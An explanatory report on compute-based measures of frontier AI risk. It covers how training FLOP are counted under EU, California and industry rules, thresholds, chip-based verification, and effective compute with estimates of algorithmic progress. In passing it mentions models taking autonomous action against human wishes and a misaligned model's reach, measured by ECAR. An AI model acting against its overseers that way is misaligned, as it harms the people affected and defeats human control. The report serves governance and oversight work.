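# Compute-Based Measures of Risk Exposure in Frontier AI: What Effective Compute Captures and What It Misses

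## Compute, exposure and risk: the basic ideas

Compute-based measures of risk use the amount of computation that went into an artificial intelligence (AI) model as an early indication of how much harm the model could do. Governments began writing such measures into rules in 2023, and some AI developers use related figures to decide when a new model needs fresh safety tests. Nobody can yet calculate a model's danger directly, but anyone with the right records can count the arithmetic operations that went into it. Getting from that count to an estimate of danger takes several steps of reasoning.

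### Operations, training and use

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares a total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the speedometer reading.

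A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts using data. Training compute (also "raw compute") is the total number of operations this takes. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first and general stage, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation.

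Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference compute is the computation it requires. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model gives a great many answers. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between inference and all of its research and training. Using more compute during inference can also improve a model's answers, because working through more intermediate steps often helps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs.

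A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. The term is relative, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since stopped being one.

Two quantities, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, come up often in AI policy. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, one chip would need about 1,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and 10,000 years to reach 10^26. Developers reach these totals by running many chips in parallel. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI puts the total at roughly 2.1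 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates assume low chip rental prices and leave out staff and everything except the final large training run, so the actual cost is higher.

Training runs above 10^25 or even 10^26 FLOP are no longer exceptional. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times the GPT-4 figure. It forecasts about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the tenfold increase from 10^25 to 10^26 takes less than a year and a half.

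### Exposure, probability and severity

Everyday talk of "risk" runs together several things that an insurer has to keep apart. Take a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. That sum is the insurer's exposure: how much a fire could affect. It carries no information about whether a fire will happen, so the insurer also needs a probability, say 1 in 1,000 a year. And most fires do not burn a house to the ground. If a typical fire destroys a quarter of the value, that quarter is the severity. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss, the average cost per year over many such houses:

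expected loss = exposure × probability × severity = $400,000 × 0.001 × 0.25 = $100

Now put a thatched cottage next door and a warehouse with sprinklers down the road (all the numbers here are invented).

| Building | Exposure | Probability of fire in a year | Share of value lost in a fire | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | $400,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | $100 |
| Thatched cottage | $400,000 | 1 in 200 | 80% | $1,600 |
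| Warehouse with sprinklers | $4,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | $100 |

An underwriter who looked only at exposure would charge the same premium for the house and the cottage, although the cottage costs sixteen times as much to cover. The underwriter would also charge ten times as much for the warehouse as for the house, although their expected losses are identical. Exposure is still worth knowing because it sets a ceiling on the loss, and an insurer who knew nothing else about the three buildings would be sensible to inspect the warehouse first. But expected loss is the product of exposure and two other factors, which can differ between buildings by more than exposure does.

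AI policy uses slightly different terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity here means the whole magnitude of the harm, so it already includes exposure, whereas insurers split that magnitude into how much was exposed and how badly it was damaged. The paper also points out that a limit on risk can use a single expected value or several pairs of likelihood and severity, and that regulators seem to prefer the pairs, at least for deaths. That preference is understandable, because few people would treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million like the risk to the house, even though both have an expected loss of $100.

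For an AI model, exposure means the people, firms and computer systems that the model could affect if it failed, if someone misused it, or if it pursued aims its developers didn't intend. Training compute doesn't directly measure any of these. Rebuilding cost is in dollars, the same unit as the loss, but compute is a count of arithmetic operations. It can measure exposure only by inference. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models will probably have more users, who will rely on them more heavily, and that this raises the stakes when something goes wrong.

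That inference is reasonable as a tendency but can be badly wrong for a particular model. Bommasani and colleagues object that training compute takes no account of how developers distribute a model or how the economy adopts it. A model on an isolated computer and an identical copy serving a billion people have the same training compute. The probability of failure may not rise with compute either. Heim and Koessler concede in a footnote that greater capability can also mean greater accuracy and robustness, which make failures rarer, and that no data show which tendency is stronger. So even a perfect measure of exposure would rank models by expected loss only if probability and severity were equal across models or rose with exposure. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question that cannot be settled by counting operations.

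### The chain from compute to harm

Compute-based measures rest on three steps of reasoning. More training compute makes a model more capable in general. A more capable model is more likely to have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous action against human wishes. Dangerous capabilities make serious harm more likely or larger.

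The step from compute to general capability has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error, or "loss", falls smoothly as training compute grows, a regularity known as a scaling law. Ability at real tasks improves less smoothly. It can appear to jump, and larger models have done worse on some tasks. Scaling laws also hold for a given training method. A better method reaches the same ability with fewer operations, and post-training or longer inference can add ability that a count of pre-training operations leaves out. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, judge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for reasons like these.

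A model's dangerous capabilities can be greater or less than its general capability suggests. A small model trained on biological data may be able to help design a toxin while being useless at nearly everything else, and a count of operations would not flag it. The same count would flag a very large model, even though that model may turn out to have only harmless abilities.

A dangerous capability leads to harm only if someone is willing and able to misuse the model, or if the model acts badly by itself with enough access to matter. Existing defences also have to fail. Erben and colleagues stress that the link between capability and harm changes over time, so an ability that is alarming when it first appears may worry people less once society has built countermeasures, some of them using AI.

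Each imperfect step also weakens the link between compute and harm. Suppose each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong by the standards of social science, and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it. The correlation between compute and harm would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in harm. The 0.8 is made up, and nobody has a good figure for the last step. Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion without numbers, calling training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

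### Why use compute at all

Heim and Koessler nonetheless think regulators should use compute, and most later defences of compute-based rules follow their argument. They rely on its correlation with capability and risk, which may be weak, and on practical advantages that rival measures lack.

Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from records of chip use. Its meaning also stays the same over time, whereas a test of ability stops distinguishing between models once they score near the top. Developers also estimate compute before a large training run, because the run needs so much money and hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins whether the model will cross a given compute threshold. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training,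 such as protection against theft of the model, before there is a finished model to test.

Compute is also hard to game. If the training method stays the same, a developer who cuts operations to avoid regulation also loses some of the capability that made the model worth regulating. A developer could more easily arrange a poor score on a particular test. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they class this as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but in either case a more capable model can fall below a fixed compute limit.

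Outsiders can in principle check a compute figure, because companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. In practice, this requires someone with the authority to check, and Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. They also note that there is no standard method of measurement.

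The last advantage is that compute costs money, so a high limit applies to rich companies but not to universities and small firms. This advantage shrinks over time if the limit stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so poorer developers can gradually afford to reach the limit.

Heim and Koessler name several better indicators of risk, including capability tests and direct estimates of risk, but these are available later or are harder to obtain. A capability test requires a trained model, a count of users requires a released one, and an estimate of risk requires knowledge that hardly anyone has. They conclude, rightly it seems, that the cruder the indicator, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be.

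### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Three kinds of threshold appear in AI policy, and they suit different decisions.

A compute threshold is a level of training compute, such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, above which a model is subject to extra duties or scrutiny. It works well for deciding which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler compare it with ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and study it thoroughly only if it does. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can reasonably be required to notify the authorities, run tests and secure the model against theft. But the threshold is a poor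 basis for deciding whether the model may be released, because a model trained with a large amount of compute may still be harmless.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. These thresholds are set at levels of tested ability. A developer might set one at the point where a model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind of threshold in companies' own safety frameworks. Capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, but it is still only a proxy. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies that set these thresholds for mostly asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely it is to do so.

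A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In principle, risk is the right quantity for deciding whether an activity may go ahead, but AI has nothing comparable to aviation's long records of well-understood failures. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to state the risk they would accept, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates improve.

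None of the three directly measures exposure, and two further ideas are meant to bring compute closer to it. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, so that models built with different methods can be compared. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) scales effective compute by a model's autonomy and reach to estimate how much a misaligned model could affect. Mehta (2026) proposed ECAR in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* with illustrative numbers and no empirical test.

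## Counting the computation used to train a model

Every compute-based measure, including ECAR, starts from a count of operations. A developer can calculate this count from the model's design or from how the chips were used, and the two methods can give different results.

### Counting from the model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error, and this takes about four more. Hence the usual shortcut:

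training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published the inputs for Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high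 and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

The shortcut also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, attention adds about 4% to the count on passages of 8,192 tokens, but about two-thirds on passages of 131,072. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore restrict the shortcut to dense models that are large relative to their input. The test for "large" seems to contain a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of input tokens, so any billion-parameter model passes unless its input has billions of tokens. The Commission probably meant the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), which is the quantity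 used in the scaling-law research it cites.

Developers can avoid such problems by counting the operations in one full training pass and multiplying by the number of passes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5% in its brief on measuring training compute.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

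training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* documentation gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs.

Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. At 30% utilisation the total is 3.3 × 10^25, and at 50% it is 5.5 × 10^25. The count from the model, 3.8 × 10^25, implies utilisation of about 35%. The two methods agree here, but an outsider who knew only the chip-hours and guessed 50% utilisation would overestimate the total by 45%.

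Estimates based on chip time can differ widely from those based on parameters and training tokens. The Commission's annex includes an unnamed "Model H", with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. If that is the model, the shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth as much. Only the higher estimate exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as "general-purpose". The published figures don't explain the gap. The chips may have run far below 50% utilisation, or they may have done work that the token count leaves out.

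Some of the disagreement between the methods has known causes. One is recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the work by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude this recomputation because it doesn't improve the model, so a developer who counts from the chips has to subtract it. Another cause is number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and both bodies count every operation equally regardless of precision. Using the peak speed for the wrong format therefore roughly doubles or halves the estimate.

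The Commission accepts either method. Providers must aim for an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%, and must document their assumptions. When they notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, they give the estimate to two significant digits.

### Which work to include

Neither method determines which computation to include in the total. This matters more now that developers use a lot of compute in stages other than pre-training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

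Rule-makers all count post-training compute. Counting it takes some care when a developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and training rewards the good ones. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more. A developer who counts only the training operations misses every attempt that training didn't use. Reinforcement learning can require a lot of compute. The Epoch AI article puts the amount for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model.

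Rule-makers disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, although the same article calls that a relatively extreme case. The Commission counts this compute even for samples the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. It doesn't count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data.

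The hardest case is distillation, in which a student model can gain much of a teacher's ability with a small fraction of the teacher's training compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to run it to write private training data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this kind of exclusion a loophole and would count everything a developer spends upstream of the finished system. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made partly by distilling its stronger R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 omits the cost of training R1. They had praised the Commission's draft for counting the teacher's training compute, but the final text excludes it.

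The Commission's choice has some merit. One teacher can train a dozen students, and adding its full compute to each student's total would count the same operations a dozen times. It would also give a weak student a very high total if its teacher was very large. Still, Casper and colleagues have the better argument if the purpose is to decide which models deserve a closer look. A false alarm then leads to some unneeded paperwork and testing, whereas leaving out the teacher can hide the main source of a model's ability.

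The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It doesn't specifically address the compute used to run them, but this probably counts, because the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded runs, reasoning that the final model contains no information from them. The Commission also excludes experiments that helped only by teaching staff something. Casper and colleagues would include abandoned branches, because they think developers could otherwise leave substantial parts of a project out of the count. They acknowledge that basic research used for several models is a grey area.

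Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risk to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold doesn't discourage precautions. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that regulators could audit. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts anything that updates the model's parameters, including training it to refuse.

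California's SB 53 (2025) has the least detail. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The act has no provision on synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or abandoned runs.

| Work | Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI's estimates |
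|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless purely for safety | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes | No |
| Training the teacher | No | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, unless openly available | No |
| Training reward models | No | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes | No |
| Discarded runs | Generally no | Not addressed | No | Yes | No |

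### One pipeline under three rules

In this invented example, a company wants a fast, cheap model with 70 billion parameters. It first trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens and keeps it in-house. The teacher generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and the company keeps the best 2 trillion. The company abandons one attempt to train the 70-billion-parameter student about halfway through, then trains it on 15 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion. Finally, it trains a reward model and uses it in post-training.

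| Work | FLOP | Epoch AI's practice | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6.3 × 10^24 | counted | counted | counted |
| Post-training the student | 1.0 × 10^24 | counted | counted | counted |
| Writing the synthetic text | 4.0 × 10^24 | – | counted | counted |
| Abandoned attempt | 3.0 × 10^24 | – | – | counted |
| Training the reward model | 0.3 × 10^24 | – | – | counted |
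| Training the teacher | 36 × 10^24 | – | – | counted |
| **Total** | | **7.3 × 10^24** | **1.13 × 10^25** | **5.06 × 10^25** |

The same model falls below 10^25 by Epoch AI's method, slightly above it under the Commission's rules, and five times above it on the principles of Casper and colleagues. California's threshold is 10^26, and the methods would also disagree about whether a model with every stage ten times larger exceeds it. That model would total 7.3 × 10^25 under a narrow reading of SB 53, below the threshold, and 1.13 × 10^26 by the Commission's method, above it.

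Even the Commission's own conclusion could easily change. The true total of 1.13 × 10^25 is within 30% of a reported 8.7 × 10^24, so a provider could make an acceptable estimate in good faith and conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the synthetic text were public, the total would drop to 7.3 × 10^24 without any change to the model. Casper and colleagues, who foresee a version of this problem, generally exempt free, open resources but suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

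They also recommend a separate threshold for cost. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes almost none. A developer can substitute one for the other, so a rule that limits both compute and cost would be harder to avoid.

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies start from a model that another developer has trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A fraction makes more sense than a fixed number because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

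A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer used 10^26 FLOP and kept the number secret, a company that modifies the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider, although it added only 5% to the training compute. Conversely, the test compares each modification separately with the original model, so three companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them becoming a provider.

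This allowance does not apply to original developers. The Commission treats everything they do to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute used in all their later training counts toward the model's total.

SB 53 has no one-third rule. As in Europe, developers who keep extending their own models have to keep adding to the count. It is less clear how the act treats a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model, because the model's count includes the original run. But the act defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test, and a start-up that contributed 10^23 operations probably isn't one. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for this case. A California Assembly analysis gives it as 3 × 10^25 operations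 spent on fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

### Estimates from outside

Outsiders rarely have the inputs for either method when a model is closed, meaning its developer doesn't release the parameters. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies then selling reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or its use of compute. Much of their guidance to the Commission drew on informal conversations with employees. The Epoch AI article treats it as uncertain whether OpenAI built its o1 model on GPT-4o, and describes its compute figures for the later o3 as speculative.

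Errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose leaks suggest that a developer used between 40,000 and 60,000 H100s for 60 to 100 days. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total lies between 6 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a fourfold range that includes California's threshold. If the developer might have used 8-bit numbers, the upper end doubles to about 5 × 10^26. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. But this range covers only one training run and excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data and for any other work on other chips. Estimates for closed models therefore need wide error bars. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence labels on its estimates have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024.

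Such estimates can identify models far above or below a threshold, but they are a poor basis for judging models near it.

### What compute providers could confirm

Regulators mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of checking these reports. A developer with a reason to report a low figure could choose assumptions that reduce it or leave out some of the computation, and the regulator might have no other figure to compare it with.

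Companies that rent out chips could help measure training computation, because their billing records already show the type of chip, the hours of use and the network connections. Ansari rates this source as usable today. The records cover three of the four factors in the hardware formula, so they put a ceiling on the total even when utilisation is unknown. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 28 million H100 hours at full speed with 16-bit numbers, or half that with 8-bit numbers. A customer who rented 5 million hours and had no other chips therefore can't have crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

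The ceiling is less useful for large customers, since their actual use may be a third of it. Billing records don't show whether the chips were training the final model, running an abandoned experiment or answering users' questions, and the inclusion rules depend on that distinction. One provider's records also don't cover chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

Ansari cites software classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and memory traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise the work. Electricity meters show that a site is doing a lot of computation, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

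A counter built into the chip would measure computation more directly. H100s already have performance counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging and are easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built, tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

The simplest check is to have a developer count both ways and explain any gap. Erben and colleagues discuss this method, along with others such as protection for whistleblowers. The EU can now legally ask developers to do this, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists requests for information and for access to a model among the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. California is at an earlier stage. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology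 to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model meets it.

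## Effective compute: adjusting the count for better algorithms

Developers keep finding better model designs, training settings and data, so 10^25 FLOP produces a far more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2020. Even a perfect count of operations is therefore not enough to compare models from different years. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring the computation that a fixed training recipe, called the reference method, would need to match a given model's performance.

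### Definition and a worked example

The usual formula is a single multiplication:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho explains the effective compute multiplier with a graph of ability against training compute. Each method has its own rising line. A better method's line is further to the left because it reaches any given ability with less compute, and the horizontal gap between two methods' lines is the multiplier.

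Researchers call this multiplier a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C/f(C). The gain is then f(C). If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP and the new one 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. A model trained with the new method has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP, although its developer used only a quarter of that.

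The notation allows the gain to vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the function f, which covers all scales, from the multiplier, which is the value of f at one scale. Published figures are nearly always multipliers, and anyone who applies one to a model of a different size assumes that f is constant. The gain is undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new model's performance, because no amount of compute will then close the gap.

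If methods improve threefold a year, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP two years after the reference year has a multiplier of 3 × 3 = 9 and an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^27 reference-year FLOP. If they improve twofold a year, the multiplier is 4 and the effective compute is 1.2 × 10^27. The table extends this to five years and adds a rate of tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for current progress.

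| Yearly gain | Effective compute after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 × 10^27 | 9.6 × 10^27 |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^28 |
| Tenfold | 3.0 × 10^28 | 3.0 × 10^31 |

Assuming a threefold rather than a twofold yearly gain raises the estimate of effective compute by a factor of (3/2)^t after t years, which is 2.25 after two years and 7.6 after five. The gap passes the European Commission's 30% margin for estimates of raw compute after about eight months. A developer can reduce the gap by choosing a recent reference method, but each change of reference makes the new figures incompatible with the old ones unless someone measures the gain between the two methods.

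### Fitting the record of past models

One way to estimate the multiplier is to look for a trend in models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and the remaining letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a model from 2022 behaves like a larger model from 2014 trained on more text. Their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is the growth rate that best fits the data.

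They fitted this to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published and newly measured losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and chose one. By that version's estimate, better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or multiply it by about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

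The paper's best-known figure is an extrapolation from this rate. Between 2014 and 2023, improvements in pre-training methods would have been equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Later papers often date the figure from 2012, when the dataset begins. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that no gain in their data reaches even 10,000-fold. Nobody in 2014 used 2023 amounts of compute with 2014 methods, so the comparison is with models that never existed. Ho and colleagues also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, so the 22,000-fold figure includes both.

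The equation also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, which they are not. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to data, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when skill and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

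Some evidence suggests that the actual bias is upward. In this kind of model, the rate of progress equals the effect of a passing year on loss divided by β, the effect of more data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. A β nine times too small makes the estimated rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Ho and colleagues had attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their dataset, but Ho has since called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

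Because growth compounds, a ninefold error in the rate changes the total by much more than ninefold. A 22,000-fold gain is about e^10, so a ninth of the growth rate would give e^1.1, or roughly a threefold gain in a decade. That seems too low, because controlled experiments have found larger gains even in tiny models. Selection bias therefore probably explains only part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

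### Removing innovations one at a time

Whitfill recommends experiments, in which the researcher, rather than the developer, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran a set of these experiments, called ablations. They took a modern language model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

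The test model was a transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is more than 100,000 times as big. Most components mattered little. Common schedules for the learning rate, for example, differed by less than 5%. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain. AdamW, now the standard procedure for updating parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler one. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range.

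The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. For changes since the first transformers, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain 1.33. In both cases, multiplying overstated the gain by a factor of nearly three. Gundlach and colleagues liken this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved. A developer who multiplied the results of in-house ablations could overstate effective compute in the same way.

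### Gains that grow with scale

The total gain of 7.9-fold is far below 22,000-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) raises it to only about 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text, and fitted a curve to each family.

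After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9, the loss of each family falls as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. With equal exponents the power would be zero and the gain constant. Here, each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.9. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 above the floor it needs 29 times as much. Reaching the lower loss takes the LSTM about 100 times more compute, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, which matches the rise from 7.9 to 29.

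By contrast, a transformer without the post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that those improvements help about equally at every scale.

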